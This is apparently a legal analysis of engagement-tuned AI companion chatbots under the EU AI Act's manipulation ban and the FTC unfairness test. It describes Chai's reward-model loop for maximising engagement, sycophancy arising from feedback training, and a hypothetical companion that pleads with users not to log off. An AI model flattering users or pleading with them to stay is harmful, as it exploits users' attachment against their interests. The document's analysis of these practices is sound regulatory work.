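# Engagement-Optimized AI Companions and the Legal Thresholds for Harmful Manipulation

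## Companion chatbots and the laws in question

A companion chatbot is a conversational AI product designed or widely used for an ongoing emotional relationship with the user. People talk to the same character from day to day as they would to a friend, partner or confidant, mostly by text and sometimes by voice. Many companies tune these products to keep people talking and paying. Regulators and courts in the European Union and the United States now have to decide whether such tuning is lawful, which depends largely on how serious the resulting harm must be before a prohibition applies.

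Replika and Character.AI are dedicated companion apps. Replika gives each user a customisable friend or partner, while Character.AI hosts a large number of characters, many of them made by other users. ChatGPT and Meta AI are general assistants that most people use to look something up or get work done, but some people treat them as companions. Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), a survey report from an American children's advocacy group, counts both kinds of use. California's SB 243, a statute in force since January 2026, covers systems that give "adaptive, human-like responses" and can keep up a relationship over several interactions. According to Mondaq's *AI Chatbots Face Rising Legal And Legislative Scrutiny*, the statute excludes customer-service bots, video game features and voice assistants such as Alexa. Its definition depends mainly on what a system can do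 rather than how the firm markets it, so a general assistant could arguably fall under it too.

### How many people use them

About half of American adults (49%) use chatbots, but 10% use them for emotional support or advice, and 4%, or something like ten million people, use them for companionship. These figures come from *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults conducted in February 2026. It also found that 44% use ChatGPT, 14% Meta AI and only 3% Character.ai. About three times as many adults use chatbots for emotional support or advice as use Character.ai, so most of that support must come from other products, probably general assistants.

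Estimates of how many teenagers use AI companions vary widely with the question asked. CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*, a summary by California's school boards association of Common Sense Media's 2025 survey, reports that 72% of 13- to 17-year-olds had used AI companions, 52% used them regularly and 13% used them daily. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), based on an autumn 2025 survey, reports that 16% had used chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. Both can be right because Common Sense Media told respondents that chatting with a companion about "your day, interests, or anything on your mind" counted as use, which includes a good deal of idle curiosity. eMarketer's *One-Third of Teens Use AI Companions for Social or Relational Purposes* (2025) reports from the same data that only a third had a social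 or relational purpose. About a third of Common Sense Media's 1,060 respondents also came from a panel that was not a random sample. The 72% is better read as the share of teenagers who have tried a companion than as the share who are attached to one.

A newer survey, Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), included younger children. It questioned 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17 in March 2026 and found that 67% had used chatbots. Of those who use AI in any form, 37% had discussed feelings or personal problems with it, and a quarter of that group sometimes felt that AI understood them better than most people do. Twenty percent of AI users, and 42% of daily users, said a month without it would be hard. Emotional dependence means relying on a companion so much that its absence causes distress or its use displaces other parts of life. The last question is weak evidence of such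 dependence because it covered homework help as well as conversation.

### How engagement tuning works

Engagement optimization, or engagement tuning, means adjusting a product to raise measures such as session length, return visits, user ratings or subscription renewals. Chai, a companion app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters, has published an unusually frank account of how it does this. That paper, *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023), treats engagement as the property that a social chatbot should maximise and describes five steps for doing so.

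1. The company logs how many messages users send per session, how often they press the button for a different reply, what star ratings they give, and whether they are still active thirty days after their first conversation.
2. Software works back through the logs and labels each reply as engaging or not. Under the simplest rule, a reply is engaging if the user sent another message after it, and the reply after which the user left is a failure. Nobody needs to read the conversation.
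3. A small language model, the reward model, trains on these labels. For a candidate reply *r* it estimates the probability P(engaging | *r*, conversation so far).
4. When a user writes something, the chatbot drafts four replies. The reward model scores them, and the user sees only the winner.
5. The company assigns new users at random to the old or the new version, at least 10,000 to each, and compares how many remain over the following thirty days.

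The results depended on which behaviour the reward model was trained to predict. The changes below are relative to the same chatbot without a reward model.

| Behaviour predicted | Conversation length | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User sends another message | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The target that lengthened conversations the most did the least to bring people back. Session length and loyalty are therefore different goals, and a firm that tunes for session length has chosen to do so. Longer sessions are also weak evidence of manipulation. Irvine and colleagues found that an artificial one-second delay shortened conversations by 3%, so speeding up a server would lengthen them. Their paper is a rough preprint with placeholders where some numbers should be, and its chatbot is primitive by current standards.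 The percentages may not carry over to a modern product, but the procedure does not depend on the model's size or age.

Chai's filter chose among the chatbot's drafts without changing the chatbot itself, but a developer can also train the model on the same kind of signal. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) compared several signals from a deployed chatbot and chose the "Love" reaction as its reward because it correlated most strongly with user retention after 14 days. Users tended to give Love reactions to encouraging and positive replies. Training on such a signal is one way a product can become sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with, praise or validate the user more than the facts warrant, even if no one intended it. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) tested different rewards on simulated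 dialogues. Rewarding user agreement alone recovered 95% of the gain in predicted retention that a broad mix of signals produced. Because the experiment did not measure whether real users stayed, it gives reason to suspect, but does not show, that flattery is an easy way to retain people.

Ratings and session lengths can also feed a product decision, with no training at all. A manager compares two versions of a feature, sees which one keeps more users, and ships it. The features that matter most for companions are personas, memory, notifications and paywalls:

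- Personas belong to what designers call anthropomorphic design: features that make a system seem human, such as expressed feelings or a remembered shared past. In its complaint against Character.AI, the Kentucky Attorney General quotes the company's own marketing line that its characters are "good at pretending to be real".
- Memory lets the companion refer back to a user's job, worries or last conversation. It plausibly makes leaving costlier, since a rival app would have to start from nothing.
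- Notifications reach people who have closed the app. If the message comes in the persona's voice, ignoring it may feel more like ignoring a friend than like dismissing an advertisement.
- Paywalls put a price on parts of the relationship. Character.AI made most of its revenue in 2025 from a $9.99 monthly plan with extras such as voice calls, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*.

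The details in these bullets about Character.AI's marketing and prices are on record, but the effects of memory and notifications are inferences from how those features work.

Chai has documented its own practice, but that doesn't establish that every competitor runs the same loop. According to National Law Review's *Privacy Tip #512*, state attorneys general have asserted that Character.AI uses chat content and usage patterns for personalization, monetization and training. That assertion does not show that the company trained its characters to prolong sessions. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. Law Street Media's *A New Wave of Litigation Over AI Chatbots* lists Character.AI, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI among the recipients, but not Replika's maker or Chai.

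### How the firms earn from it

More engagement does not always bring more profit. Under a flat subscription, an extra hour of conversation adds to the firm's computing costs and earns nothing unless it helps to win a renewal. With advertising, the extra hour brings in money directly. Sacra's *Character.AI unit economics mismatch*, an investor-research page, describes Replika as leaning towards subscriptions and reports that Chai has over 10 million users and about $40 million in annual recurring revenue.

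Character.AI tried both models and filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy* reported from court documents that the company had roughly 12 million active users and was losing $8–9 million a month. Finance.ua's *Первый громкий крах ИИ-стартапа. Почему Character. ai продают*, a Russian-language digest of reporting on the filings, puts average use at two hours a day and August's revenue at $2.8 million from subscriptions and $2.5 million from advertising. Revenue was about 44 cents per active user, while computing alone cost 58 cents. Legal costs contributed to the collapse, but Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026) reports that the company's filings describe the business as unsustainable even without them. A company in this position needs users who return, pay or watch advertisements,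 and long sessions help only insofar as they lead to that.

Users' conversations with companion chatbots are also a commercial asset. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reported on 30 November that 42 attorneys general were trying to stop a sale planned for the next day, and that the $10 million deal put no privacy limits on the buyer.

### Three bodies of law

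Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans several practices outright, including the use of purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban has applied since February 2025. National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement and can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms. Users can complain to an authority, but the Act itself gives them no right to damages.

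In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair practices, meaning those that cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits. The FTC enforces it, usually by ordering the company to stop the practice, and the order may also require changes to the product. Fines generally come only if the company breaks that order or has broken a more specific rule. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reported a broad new investigation of possible unfair or deceptive acts by AI companies. State attorneys general bring similar cases under their own consumer laws.

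Product liability works through private lawsuits, in which an injured user, or the family of one who died, must show that the maker's product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. A design defect is a flaw in the product's design rather than a fault in one copy. A maker that loses pays damages, though many cases end earlier. Character.AI and Google agreed in early 2026 to settle several suits by families, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. In the United States, product liability is mostly state law. In the EU, a revised directive treats software as a product, recognises medically established psychological damage, and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

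### The worked case

Real disputes come with contested facts, sealed documents and, very often, a child. To compare the laws on equal terms it helps to have one set of facts that nobody disputes. **The following app is invented.**

- It has 1 million users, all of them adults.
- Its maker tunes it on session length.
- When users say goodbye, the companion pleads with them to stay.
- After the tuning, average daily use rises from 40 to 55 minutes.
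- Most users say they are glad of it.
- One user in 1,000 deteriorates seriously.

Among a million users, one in 1,000 is 1,000 people. The extra 15 minutes a day adds up to about 91 hours a year for the average user, though 55 minutes a day is still less than half the use reported for Character.AI. The facts don't establish whether the app caused the 1,000 deteriorations, since some of any million adults will get worse for unrelated reasons, or whether anyone at the company decided that the app should plead. Under a labelling rule like Chai's, a reply to "goodnight" counts as a success if it draws one more message from the user, so a reward model could learn to score pleading highly even if no designer wrote it.

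People hold three views on whether designs like this one break the law. Some argue that existing law forbids them, because exploiting users' attachment to keep them online is manipulative and serious harm to some users is foreseeable. Others argue that the designs fall short of the legal thresholds, because emotional appeal is not in itself manipulation and there is too little evidence that it causes serious harm. A third group argues that harm thresholds are the wrong test, and that the law should regulate the design or the relationship directly, without requiring proof of harm.

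## The EU ban on manipulative AI, condition by condition

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act bans manipulative and deceptive techniques. Article 5(1)(b) bans exploiting people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their social or economic situation. The Act leaves most of the important terms undefined, including "significant harm". The fullest official reading is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025), which the Commission approved in February 2025. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Regulators do rely on them, however. For example, *Prohibited practices*, an overview of Article 5 by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, follows them closely. The guidelines were still current in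 June 2026, when the Commission's download page, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), listed only the 2025 text and its translations.

Article 5(1)(a) applies only if all four of these conditions hold:

1. Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
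3. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to the person, to someone else or to a group, or is reasonably likely to do so.

The technique must also plausibly cause the behaviour, and the behaviour must plausibly cause the harm. The ban does not cover a companion that manipulates people without seriously harming them, or one that harms people by giving advice that is mistaken but not manipulative.

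The European Commission says the scope of Article 5 "should be interpreted narrowly" because the article carries the Act's highest fines. But it also tells authorities to aim for a high level of protection when they assess harm, and to count indirect and systemic effects as well as immediate ones.

### The product and its market

The market condition covers almost any commercial companion, including free products and general-purpose systems, so OpenAI could not avoid the ban on the ground that it never sold ChatGPT as a companion. The European Commission expects providers of general-purpose chatbots to build in safeguards against harmful manipulation before launch. The Act exempts research and development only until a product reaches the market, and the exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions. Article 5 would therefore apply if a company ran randomised trials of the kind Chai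 described on live users in the EU.

### The technique

A system meets the ban's condition on techniques if it uses any one of three kinds. Subliminal techniques work outside conscious awareness, such as images shown too briefly to notice. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information that changes what people do. Purposefully manipulative techniques matter most for companions. The European Commission defines them as techniques designed, or objectively aiming, to influence behaviour "in a manner that undermines their individual autonomy and free choices". They typically exploit cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or a person's circumstances.

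This condition covers more than the word "purposefully" suggests. A technique can qualify even if the user recognises that the companion is trying to stop her leaving, provided she is unable to resist it. No human has to intend the manipulation either. The European Commission gives the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques because training on human feedback happens to reward them. A reward model like Chai's could come to favour pleading in much the same way. Manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental" is exempt if the company has taken appropriate steps against any significant harm that is reasonably likely.

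One of the main disputes is whether an emotional appeal counts as manipulation or as lawful persuasion, which the Act does not ban. The ban also covers deceptive techniques, so an appeal might fall under it that way instead. The European Commission accepts that the Act's separate requirement for chatbots to make clear that they are not human lowers the risk of deception, but adds in a footnote that people may still be deceived. It gives no example in which a chatbot's professed feelings count as false information. It is therefore unclear whether "I'll be lonely without you" is a deceptive technique, a manipulative one or simply part of a fiction that the user has agreed to.

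### The distorted decision

Material distortion means a substantial effect on behaviour. The Act also requires that a person's ability to make an informed decision be impaired. According to the European Commission, an informed decision requires understanding the options, the risks and benefits of each, and the AI system's possible effects on one's own behaviour. Few users of a companion app can know how its tuning affects them, but that ignorance alone does not meet the condition, because the technique must cause the impairment.

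A system meets this condition if it is capable of causing the distortion, even if it hasn't done so yet. An authority can judge this from the circumstances, existing science and any data on real use. The European Commission adds that it doesn't matter how long the harm takes to appear, and gives addiction-like behaviour as an example. This helps regulators deal with AI companions, since a habit of using one may take months to do damage.

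To decide whether a technique impairs people's decisions, the European Commission borrows the "average consumer" of EU consumer law, a person who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. Under the AI Act, this becomes the average individual in the group the system targets. The test is not statistical, so an authority does not have to prove that a given percentage of users changed their behaviour. Nor does it assume perfect rationality, since the Court of Justice accepted in *Compass Banca*, a 2024 judgment that the Commission cites, that cognitive biases may impair a consumer's decisions.

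Judging manipulation by its effect on the average person can miss serious harm to a minority, such as users who struggle to ignore a companion's plea to stay when most can. The European Commission therefore allows an exception where the effect on the average person is difficult or ineffective to assess, for instance because the manipulation is highly personalised or harms specific vulnerable groups. An authority may then consider the effect on particular individuals. A companion that remembers each user's job, family and worries is highly personalised, so the exception could plausibly become the norm in companion cases. But authorities don't have to use it, and no court has to accept it.

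### Significant harm

The harm may be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Psychological harm matters most for companions, and the European Commission concedes that it is harder to measure, can build up over time and may not be apparent at first. Harms can also compound, as in one of the Commission's examples, where addictive design causes anxiety and depression, which then lead to insomnia and other physical problems.

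To work out how much harm is significant, the Commission draws on other areas of EU law. The two judgments it cites are both about nature conservation, and one of them concerned cockle fishing in the Wadden Sea, so the guidance that they offer on a user's state of mind is rather remote. From this it derives five considerations:

- Severity concerns how bad the harm is, with weight on objective and observable effects.
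- Context and accumulation cover the person's existing state and the combined effect of repeated actions. Many small nudges to the same user can count together.
- Scale and intensity include how many people the harm reaches. Yet the Commission also insists that individual effects be "material and significant in each case", which leaves room for argument about whether small harms to many users add up.
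- Vulnerability lowers the threshold. Harm that would be tolerable for most adults may be significant for children, older people or people with disabilities.
- Duration and reversibility separate lasting damage, which typically qualifies, from short-term effects, which may not unless they recur often.

The European Commission gives examples of physical harm on both sides of the threshold. Injury, death and encouragement to self-harm count as significant, while bruises and temporary discomfort do not. It gives no such range for psychological harm. The closest example is a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking, where the stress of quitting is not significant harm because it is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. The Commission offers no comparable example to help an authority decide whether harm is significant when a user sleeps badly, sees friends less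 often and feels worse than a year ago.

The harm must also be reasonably likely. In assessing this, the European Commission considers it particularly relevant whether the provider could reasonably have foreseen the harm and whether it took appropriate measures to prevent it. Such measures include safe design, technical safeguards, limits on use, and clear information and controls for the user, so far as they are feasible and proportionate. They can make serious harm less likely and support the argument that any manipulation was incidental. The Commission describes a well-being chatbot that pushes some users into dangerous exercise, and concludes that the ban applies if the chatbot is capable of such harm and the provider has not taken appropriate measures to prevent it.

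Harm does not count if it comes from outside causes that the provider could neither control nor reasonably foresee. The European Commission gives the example of a user who becomes depressed because of events in their personal life unknown to the provider and unconnected with the system. Companion providers can rely on this exclusion less than providers of most other products, because people tell companions about their break-ups, job losses and bad nights. A provider whose system has stored a user's account of a bereavement would have some trouble arguing that it could not have known about it.

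### Age, disability and circumstances

Article 5(1)(b) requires the system to exploit a vulnerability that comes from a person's age, disability or specific social or economic situation. It is easier to satisfy than (a) in two respects, because it requires no manipulative or deceptive technique and no proof that the system appreciably impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision. Like (a), it also requires materially distorted behaviour and significant harm. The Bundesnetzagentur's list of conditions for (b) wrongly includes the technique condition from (a), which makes the provision look narrower than it is.

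Age covers everyone under 18 and older people whose cognitive capacities have declined. The European Commission considers children particularly likely to form attachments to AI systems. Disability includes long-term mental impairments, so a companion user with a chronic mental illness may fall under (b), but one who is only temporarily distressed would not. The social and economic category covers people in extreme poverty and members of ethnic or religious minorities, and it may extend to temporary conditions such as unemployment, heavy debt or migration status. The Commission recommends a precautionary approach for all these groups when the likelihood of significant harm is uncertain.

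Loneliness is not on the list. The European Commission does not consider it a specific social or economic situation, because anyone can be lonely, but adds that exploiting it may fall under (a). This is a large omission for companion apps, since lonely adults are presumably among their most committed users. To protect them, a regulator must prove a manipulative technique and an impaired decision, neither of which it would have to prove for a child using the same app.

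When both provisions could apply, the choice between them depends on the dominant feature of the practice. If an app works on everyone in the same way, the Commission would use (a) and consider the effect on vulnerable users when assessing the harm. If the app targets one of the listed groups, (b) applies instead.

### Three companion apps in the guidelines

The European Commission describes companion-like systems in three places, and they are the nearest thing to an official view of these products.

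| | Dependent users (paragraph 88) | Children (paragraph 116) | Outside the ban (paragraph 134) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Imitates human speech, behaviour and emotions; uses emotional cues | Human-like; simulates emotional responses | Human-like; uses affective computing, meaning software that detects or simulates emotion |
| Effect on users | Emotional dependence and addiction-like behaviour | Unhealthy attachment and manipulated engagement time | More engagement |
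| Harm | Potentially suicidal behaviour or harm to others | Anxiety, dependency and impaired social development | No serious harm, "unhealthy attachment and dependency" reasonably likely |
| Place in the guidelines | Example of psychological harm under (a) | Example of significant harm to children under (b) | Example of a system unlikely to cause significant harm |

The three systems have nearly identical designs. All of them seem human and influence the user's emotions, and the lawful one succeeds in making people use it more, so neither anthropomorphic design nor higher engagement is enough for a ban. The children's example supports this conclusion, because the Commission distinguishes it from legitimate efforts to keep users engaged that respect their autonomy and children's safety. The lawful companion is allowed because it is not reasonably likely to cause serious harm or "unhealthy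 attachment and dependency".

The Commission does not define that phrase. A footnote to the children's example cites a study of emotional dependence on Replika, but the Commission takes no definition from it. "Unhealthy" implies that some attachment to a companion is healthy, which seems right, since otherwise no companion that users became attached to could be lawful. But the Commission does not say when attachment becomes unhealthy. It could be when a user feels distress without the app, when the app displaces sleep or friends, or when the user wants to stop and can't. These tests would identify different people. A user who approves of her dependence, for example, might feel distress without the app and lose sleep or friends because of it, but not want to stop.

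It is also unclear whether dependence is itself a harm or only a path to one. In the paragraph on dependent users, dependence comes before the harm, such as suicidal behaviour. In the children's example, "dependency of the children on the service" is one of the psychological harms. In the lawful example, dependence is listed alongside serious harms, with no indication of whether it would be enough alone. If dependence is a harm, a regulator could build a case on surveys of how users feel when the app is unavailable. Otherwise, the regulator also has to show what the dependence led to.

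The European Commission says that all its examples are merely indicative and that each case needs its own assessment, so companies should not rely too heavily on the lawful example, or critics on the other two. The Commission considers the system in the lawful example permissible because it is unlikely to cause the harm that the ban requires, which restates the condition without helping anyone apply it. The Commission lists that system among those that may well be manipulative but are unlikely to do serious harm, so it has not found the design to be free of manipulation. In the example of dependent users, the system only "potentially" causes significant harm, whereas the Act requires that harm be reasonably likely.

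### The worked case under Article 5

The hypothetical app from the first section has a million adult users. Its maker tunes it to lengthen sessions, and it sends pleading messages when users say goodbye.

The market condition is met if the maker offers the app in the EU. The facts do not include where the users live, but Article 5 would not apply to a product available only in the United States, for example.

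The technique condition is probably met. The plea to stay comes just as the user has decided to leave, and it relies on the ordinary reluctance to hurt someone's feelings. If a designer wrote the pleas, they were meant to change that decision. If they emerged from training with a reward model, the case resembles the Commission's example of manipulation learned from feedback. The maker's best reply is that the pleading was an incidental by-product and that it had taken precautions. But there is no mention of precautions in the facts, and tuning on session length rewards pleas that work, so it is hard to defend calling them incidental.

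Whether the tuning distorts users' behavior is uncertain. Daily use rose by 15 minutes, or 37.5%, which is more than a trivial change. But the tuning may also have made the conversations more interesting, in which case some of the extra time reflects a free and informed choice. Most users are glad of the extra time, which supports the maker's case, at least under the average-person benchmark, though it is disputed whether such approval should count. The maker could settle much of this by giving half of new users a companion that pleads and the other half one that simply says goodnight. If use fell back to 40 minutes without the pleas, they would be the likely cause of the increase. An authority would still have to show that the pleas impaired people's decisions as well as changing them.

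Harm is also uncertain. Serious deterioration in a person's mental health would normally count as significant, particularly if it lasts. The main uncertainty is how many of the 1,000 users who deteriorated would have done so without the app, which the facts don't show. If one in 2,000 similar adults gets seriously worse over the same period without the app, there are about 500 more cases than expected. If the background rate is one in 1,000, there is no excess. An authority would also have to connect the excess to the distorted behaviour, for example by showing that the people who got worse were the ones the pleas kept online.

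Suppose that it can. The European Commission's example of a well-being chatbot suggests that harm to one user in 1,000 can be "reasonably likely", though a maker could argue that the risk to any given user is too low. In that example, it was enough that "certain users" could be expected to follow the dangerous advice, with no suggestion that most would. If the risk is really one in 1,000, it is practically certain that someone among a million users will come to harm. A maker that had these figures could hardly call the harm unforeseeable. Because the standard is objective, it would not help a maker much to have measured only session length and never checked for harm.

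The app probably falls outside (b) because it uses the same pleas on everyone, even though some of its users will be elderly, disabled or in debt. That makes (a) the natural provision. The answer would change if tuning had made the pleas strongest for a listed group, such as users with a long-term mental illness. It would also change if the users were children, because the impaired-decision requirement would no longer apply and less harm would be needed.

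So it is unclear whether the ban covers the app. A controlled comparison of users with and without the pleading would decide the matter, and the company is best placed to run one.

### Penalties and enforcement

The national authorities that can impose the Act's fines may open a case on their own initiative or after a complaint from anyone with grounds to suspect a breach. If a case crosses borders, a safeguard procedure lets the European Commission decide whether the system is a prohibited practice, so that an app's legality doesn't vary between member states.

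The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the rules on enforcement in July 2026. With a few exceptions, it gives the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the Act, sole responsibility for systems built on a general-purpose model when both come from the same company or corporate group. The AI Office also has sole responsibility for systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. ChatGPT appears to fall under the AI Office because it runs on OpenAI's own models. A small companion app that uses another company's model would normally stay under a national authority.

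The AI Office can inspect premises, examine data, order a company to explain its system and require it to keep relevant records. In a case about engagement tuning, these powers may matter more than the fine, because they give the office access to the internal experiments that show what a feature does to users. The office can also accept binding commitments from a company instead of establishing a breach, and can impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a company fails to comply. If a national authority asks the office to take up a case, the office must reply within four months.

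The Omnibus also adds two bans to Article 5, one on AI systems that generate intimate images of real people without their consent and one on systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Both apply from 2 December 2026, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (2026). The legislators explained the change to Article 5 entirely in terms of such material. The new bans affect a companion app only if it can generate such content. The wording of points (a) and (b) is unchanged, so a companion that keeps adults talking for longer than they meant to is under the same test as in February 2025.

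The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a review from early 2026 by a privacy think tank, found that a year after the bans took effect, no authority had announced any action under Article 5, against a companion or any other system. The review came too early to cover any case later in 2026. It suggests that one reason for the slow start is scattered responsibility. Authorities could enforce the bans only from August 2025, and many countries have divided the work among several bodies. A bill that Ireland published in February 2026 would split Article 5 between the central bank, the workplace relations body, the media regulator and the data protection authority, with the last two each responsible for "certain" parts. With responsibility split this way, it is not obvious which office should open a complaint about a chatbot that begs people not to log off.

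## The US unfairness test and the FTC's 2025 inquiry

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 45* (2018), makes "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" unlawful. Subsection (n) limits what the FTC may call unfair. A practice must meet three conditions, which Fair gives in nearly the statutory wording in an outline of advertising law:

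1. The practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers.
2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
3. Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended harm or used a manipulative technique, though a European authority must prove the technique under Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act. The FTC must weigh the benefits of the practice in every case, while Article 5 has no separate step for that. The FTC can also act before anyone is hurt, because the unfairness test covers practices that are "likely to cause" harm.

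If the FTC decides a case in its own administrative proceeding, the company can appeal to a federal court, but the agency's findings of fact stand if evidence supports them. In a case about companion chatbots, the commissioners would therefore be primarily responsible for weighing the studies, and the judges would mainly decide what "substantial injury" means.

### How the test came about

Congress banned unfair methods of competition in 1914 and added unfair or deceptive acts against consumers in 1938. It kept the wording general because any list of bad practices would soon be out of date. In a 1964 rule on cigarettes, the FTC named three factors for judging unfairness: whether a practice offends public policy, is unethical, or injures consumers. The Supreme Court quoted these factors with apparent approval in 1972, and the FTC then considered any one of them enough.

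The FTC's 1978 proposal to restrict advertising to children provoked a backlash, which Beales, a former director of the agency's consumer protection bureau, describes in a 2003 paper. He characterises the proposal as an attempt to ban all such advertising as "immoral, unscrupulous, and unethical". The *Washington Post* called the agency the "National Nanny". Congress refused to fund it, which closed it for several days, and barred it from using unfairness as the basis for new rules restricting advertising.

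The FTC retreated in December 1980, when the commissioners unanimously adopted the Unfairness Policy Statement, which made consumer injury the main criterion and set out the three conditions. The FTC stopped treating unethical conduct as a separate ground for unfairness but kept the option of acting on public policy alone when the policy was clear enough. Congress removed that option in 1994, when it wrote the three conditions into the statute and allowed public policy only as supporting evidence.

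This history limits what the FTC can do about companions, because many of the objections to them are moral. It can't ban a chatbot's declarations of love merely because faking love for money is distasteful. It also couldn't build a case mainly on the EU's ban or on California's SB 243. A single state's statute may not carry much weight even as evidence, since the FTC said in 1980 that it would rely heavily only on widely shared policies.

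### Emotional harm

According to the 1980 statement, substantial injury usually means losing money, though "unwarranted health and safety risks" may also qualify. Emotional impact and "other more subjective types of harm" will not ordinarily make a practice unfair. This limit is the most obvious obstacle to a claim that a companion made its users dependent.

The FTC gives the example that it would not act against an advertisement for offending some viewers' tastes or social beliefs, a much less serious effect than a user losing sleep or thinking about suicide. In a footnote, it accepts that emotional effects might count in an extreme case if someone could clearly demonstrate tangible injury, and it cites the law against debt collectors who harass people with late-night telephone calls. A companion's midnight message telling a user it misses her is somewhat similar to those calls. But Congress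 banned the calls in a separate statute, so the example doesn't show that the FTC could have stopped them as unfair.

Applied to companions, the FTC's categories would probably give these results:

| Harm claimed | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Suicide attempt or serious decline in mental health | Counts as harm to health |
| Money spent on a subscription under emotional pressure | Counts as monetary harm |
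| Lost sleep | Counts if it damages health |
| Less time with friends and family | Unclear |
| Distress when the app is unavailable | Ordinarily does not count |

Dependence would matter mainly as a cause of some other harm. A survey showing that users feel miserable without an app might help a European authority, but it wouldn't help the FTC much.

The FTC has been more willing to rely on psychological harm when children are involved. In a 2022 case against Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, it alleged that turning on voice and text chat by default for children and teenagers was unfair because it exposed them to bullying, harassment and psychological trauma. Epic settled, so no court decided whether such harm was enough to meet the unfairness test.

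Beales takes the stricter view that emotional distress is ordinarily insufficient and that the FTC shouldn't second-guess the market when the existence of an injury is in dispute. This is advice about how to use the FTC's power rather than a condition in the statute, and any company can dispute an injury. But companions fit his description of a disputed injury fairly well, and a cautious commissioner could cite his advice as a reason to wait for better evidence.

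### When attachment comes before the cost

The FTC normally expects consumers to compare products and avoid the bad ones. It intervenes when a seller "unreasonably creates or takes advantage of an obstacle" to free choice. Beales illustrates the limit with fast food and fast cars. He thinks the agency should respect people's choice to buy them if they could have chosen differently, even if the products arguably do more harm than good. On this view, the FTC should not interfere when an adult knows that companion apps can be absorbing and keeps using one.

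Attachment makes the unfairness test harder to apply. A user who signs up for a companion is free to walk away, but she doesn't yet know how it will affect her. Some months later she may know, but by then leaving means losing something she is attached to. She may never have a choice that is both informed and easy. A free trial lets people judge most products before they pay, but it could make the problem worse here because the attachment may form during the trial.

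In the 1980s case *International Harvester*, the FTC found that the company had acted unfairly by not warning farmers that fuel could erupt from its tractors. Farmers had no other way to learn of the danger, and a warning would have cost the company very little. A companion maker would be in a similar position if its own experiments showed that a feature was harming users and it kept the results to itself. A clear warning would improve its defence, at least for users who read it before becoming attached.

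There is also some precedent for treating emotional pressure as an obstacle. The 1980 statement cites a case against Arthur Murray, a chain of dance studios, whose teams of salesmen put emotional pressure on customers and refused to let them leave the room until they signed a contract. A companion that pleads with a departing user applies similar pressure, but the user can close the app at any time. The FTC also said it would act against undue influence only where the practice was close to coercion and the injury significant, so mild pleading might not be enough.

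An FTC case could be stronger if the users were susceptible to undue influence. The FTC's example of such influence is the sale of fraudulent cures to seriously ill cancer patients. Unlike Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act, the FTC doesn't limit the concept to a fixed list of groups, so it could at least argue that lonely adults are a susceptible class. Selling companionship to lonely people is not in itself an abuse, so the FTC would still need to show that the company exploited their loneliness.

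More recent cases concern dark patterns, which are interface designs that trick or push people into choices they would not otherwise make. In *FTC v. Amazon.com* (2016), a federal court held that Amazon had acted unfairly by billing parents for purchases their children made inside apps without the parents' informed consent. The parents could not reasonably have avoided charges they didn't know were possible. Epic Games agreed in 2022 to pay $245 million over charges that the FTC blamed partly on confusing buttons and partly on children buying things without permission.

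These cases help the FTC more with children than with adults. A parent who isn't in the conversation can't see a child's attachment forming, much as Amazon's customers couldn't see the charges building up, but an adult user is present throughout. The cases also involved money and a particular moment when something went wrong, whereas attachment forms gradually and may cost nothing. A companion that begged users not to cancel a paid subscription would be much closer to these cases than one that begged them to keep chatting at bedtime.

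### Benefits depend on what counts as the practice

The FTC finds a practice unfair only if its net effect is harmful. It considers the product's price and quality, and the burdens a remedy would impose, including any reduced incentive to innovate. AI companions give many people comfort and entertainment, which would weigh against a finding that companionship itself is unfair.

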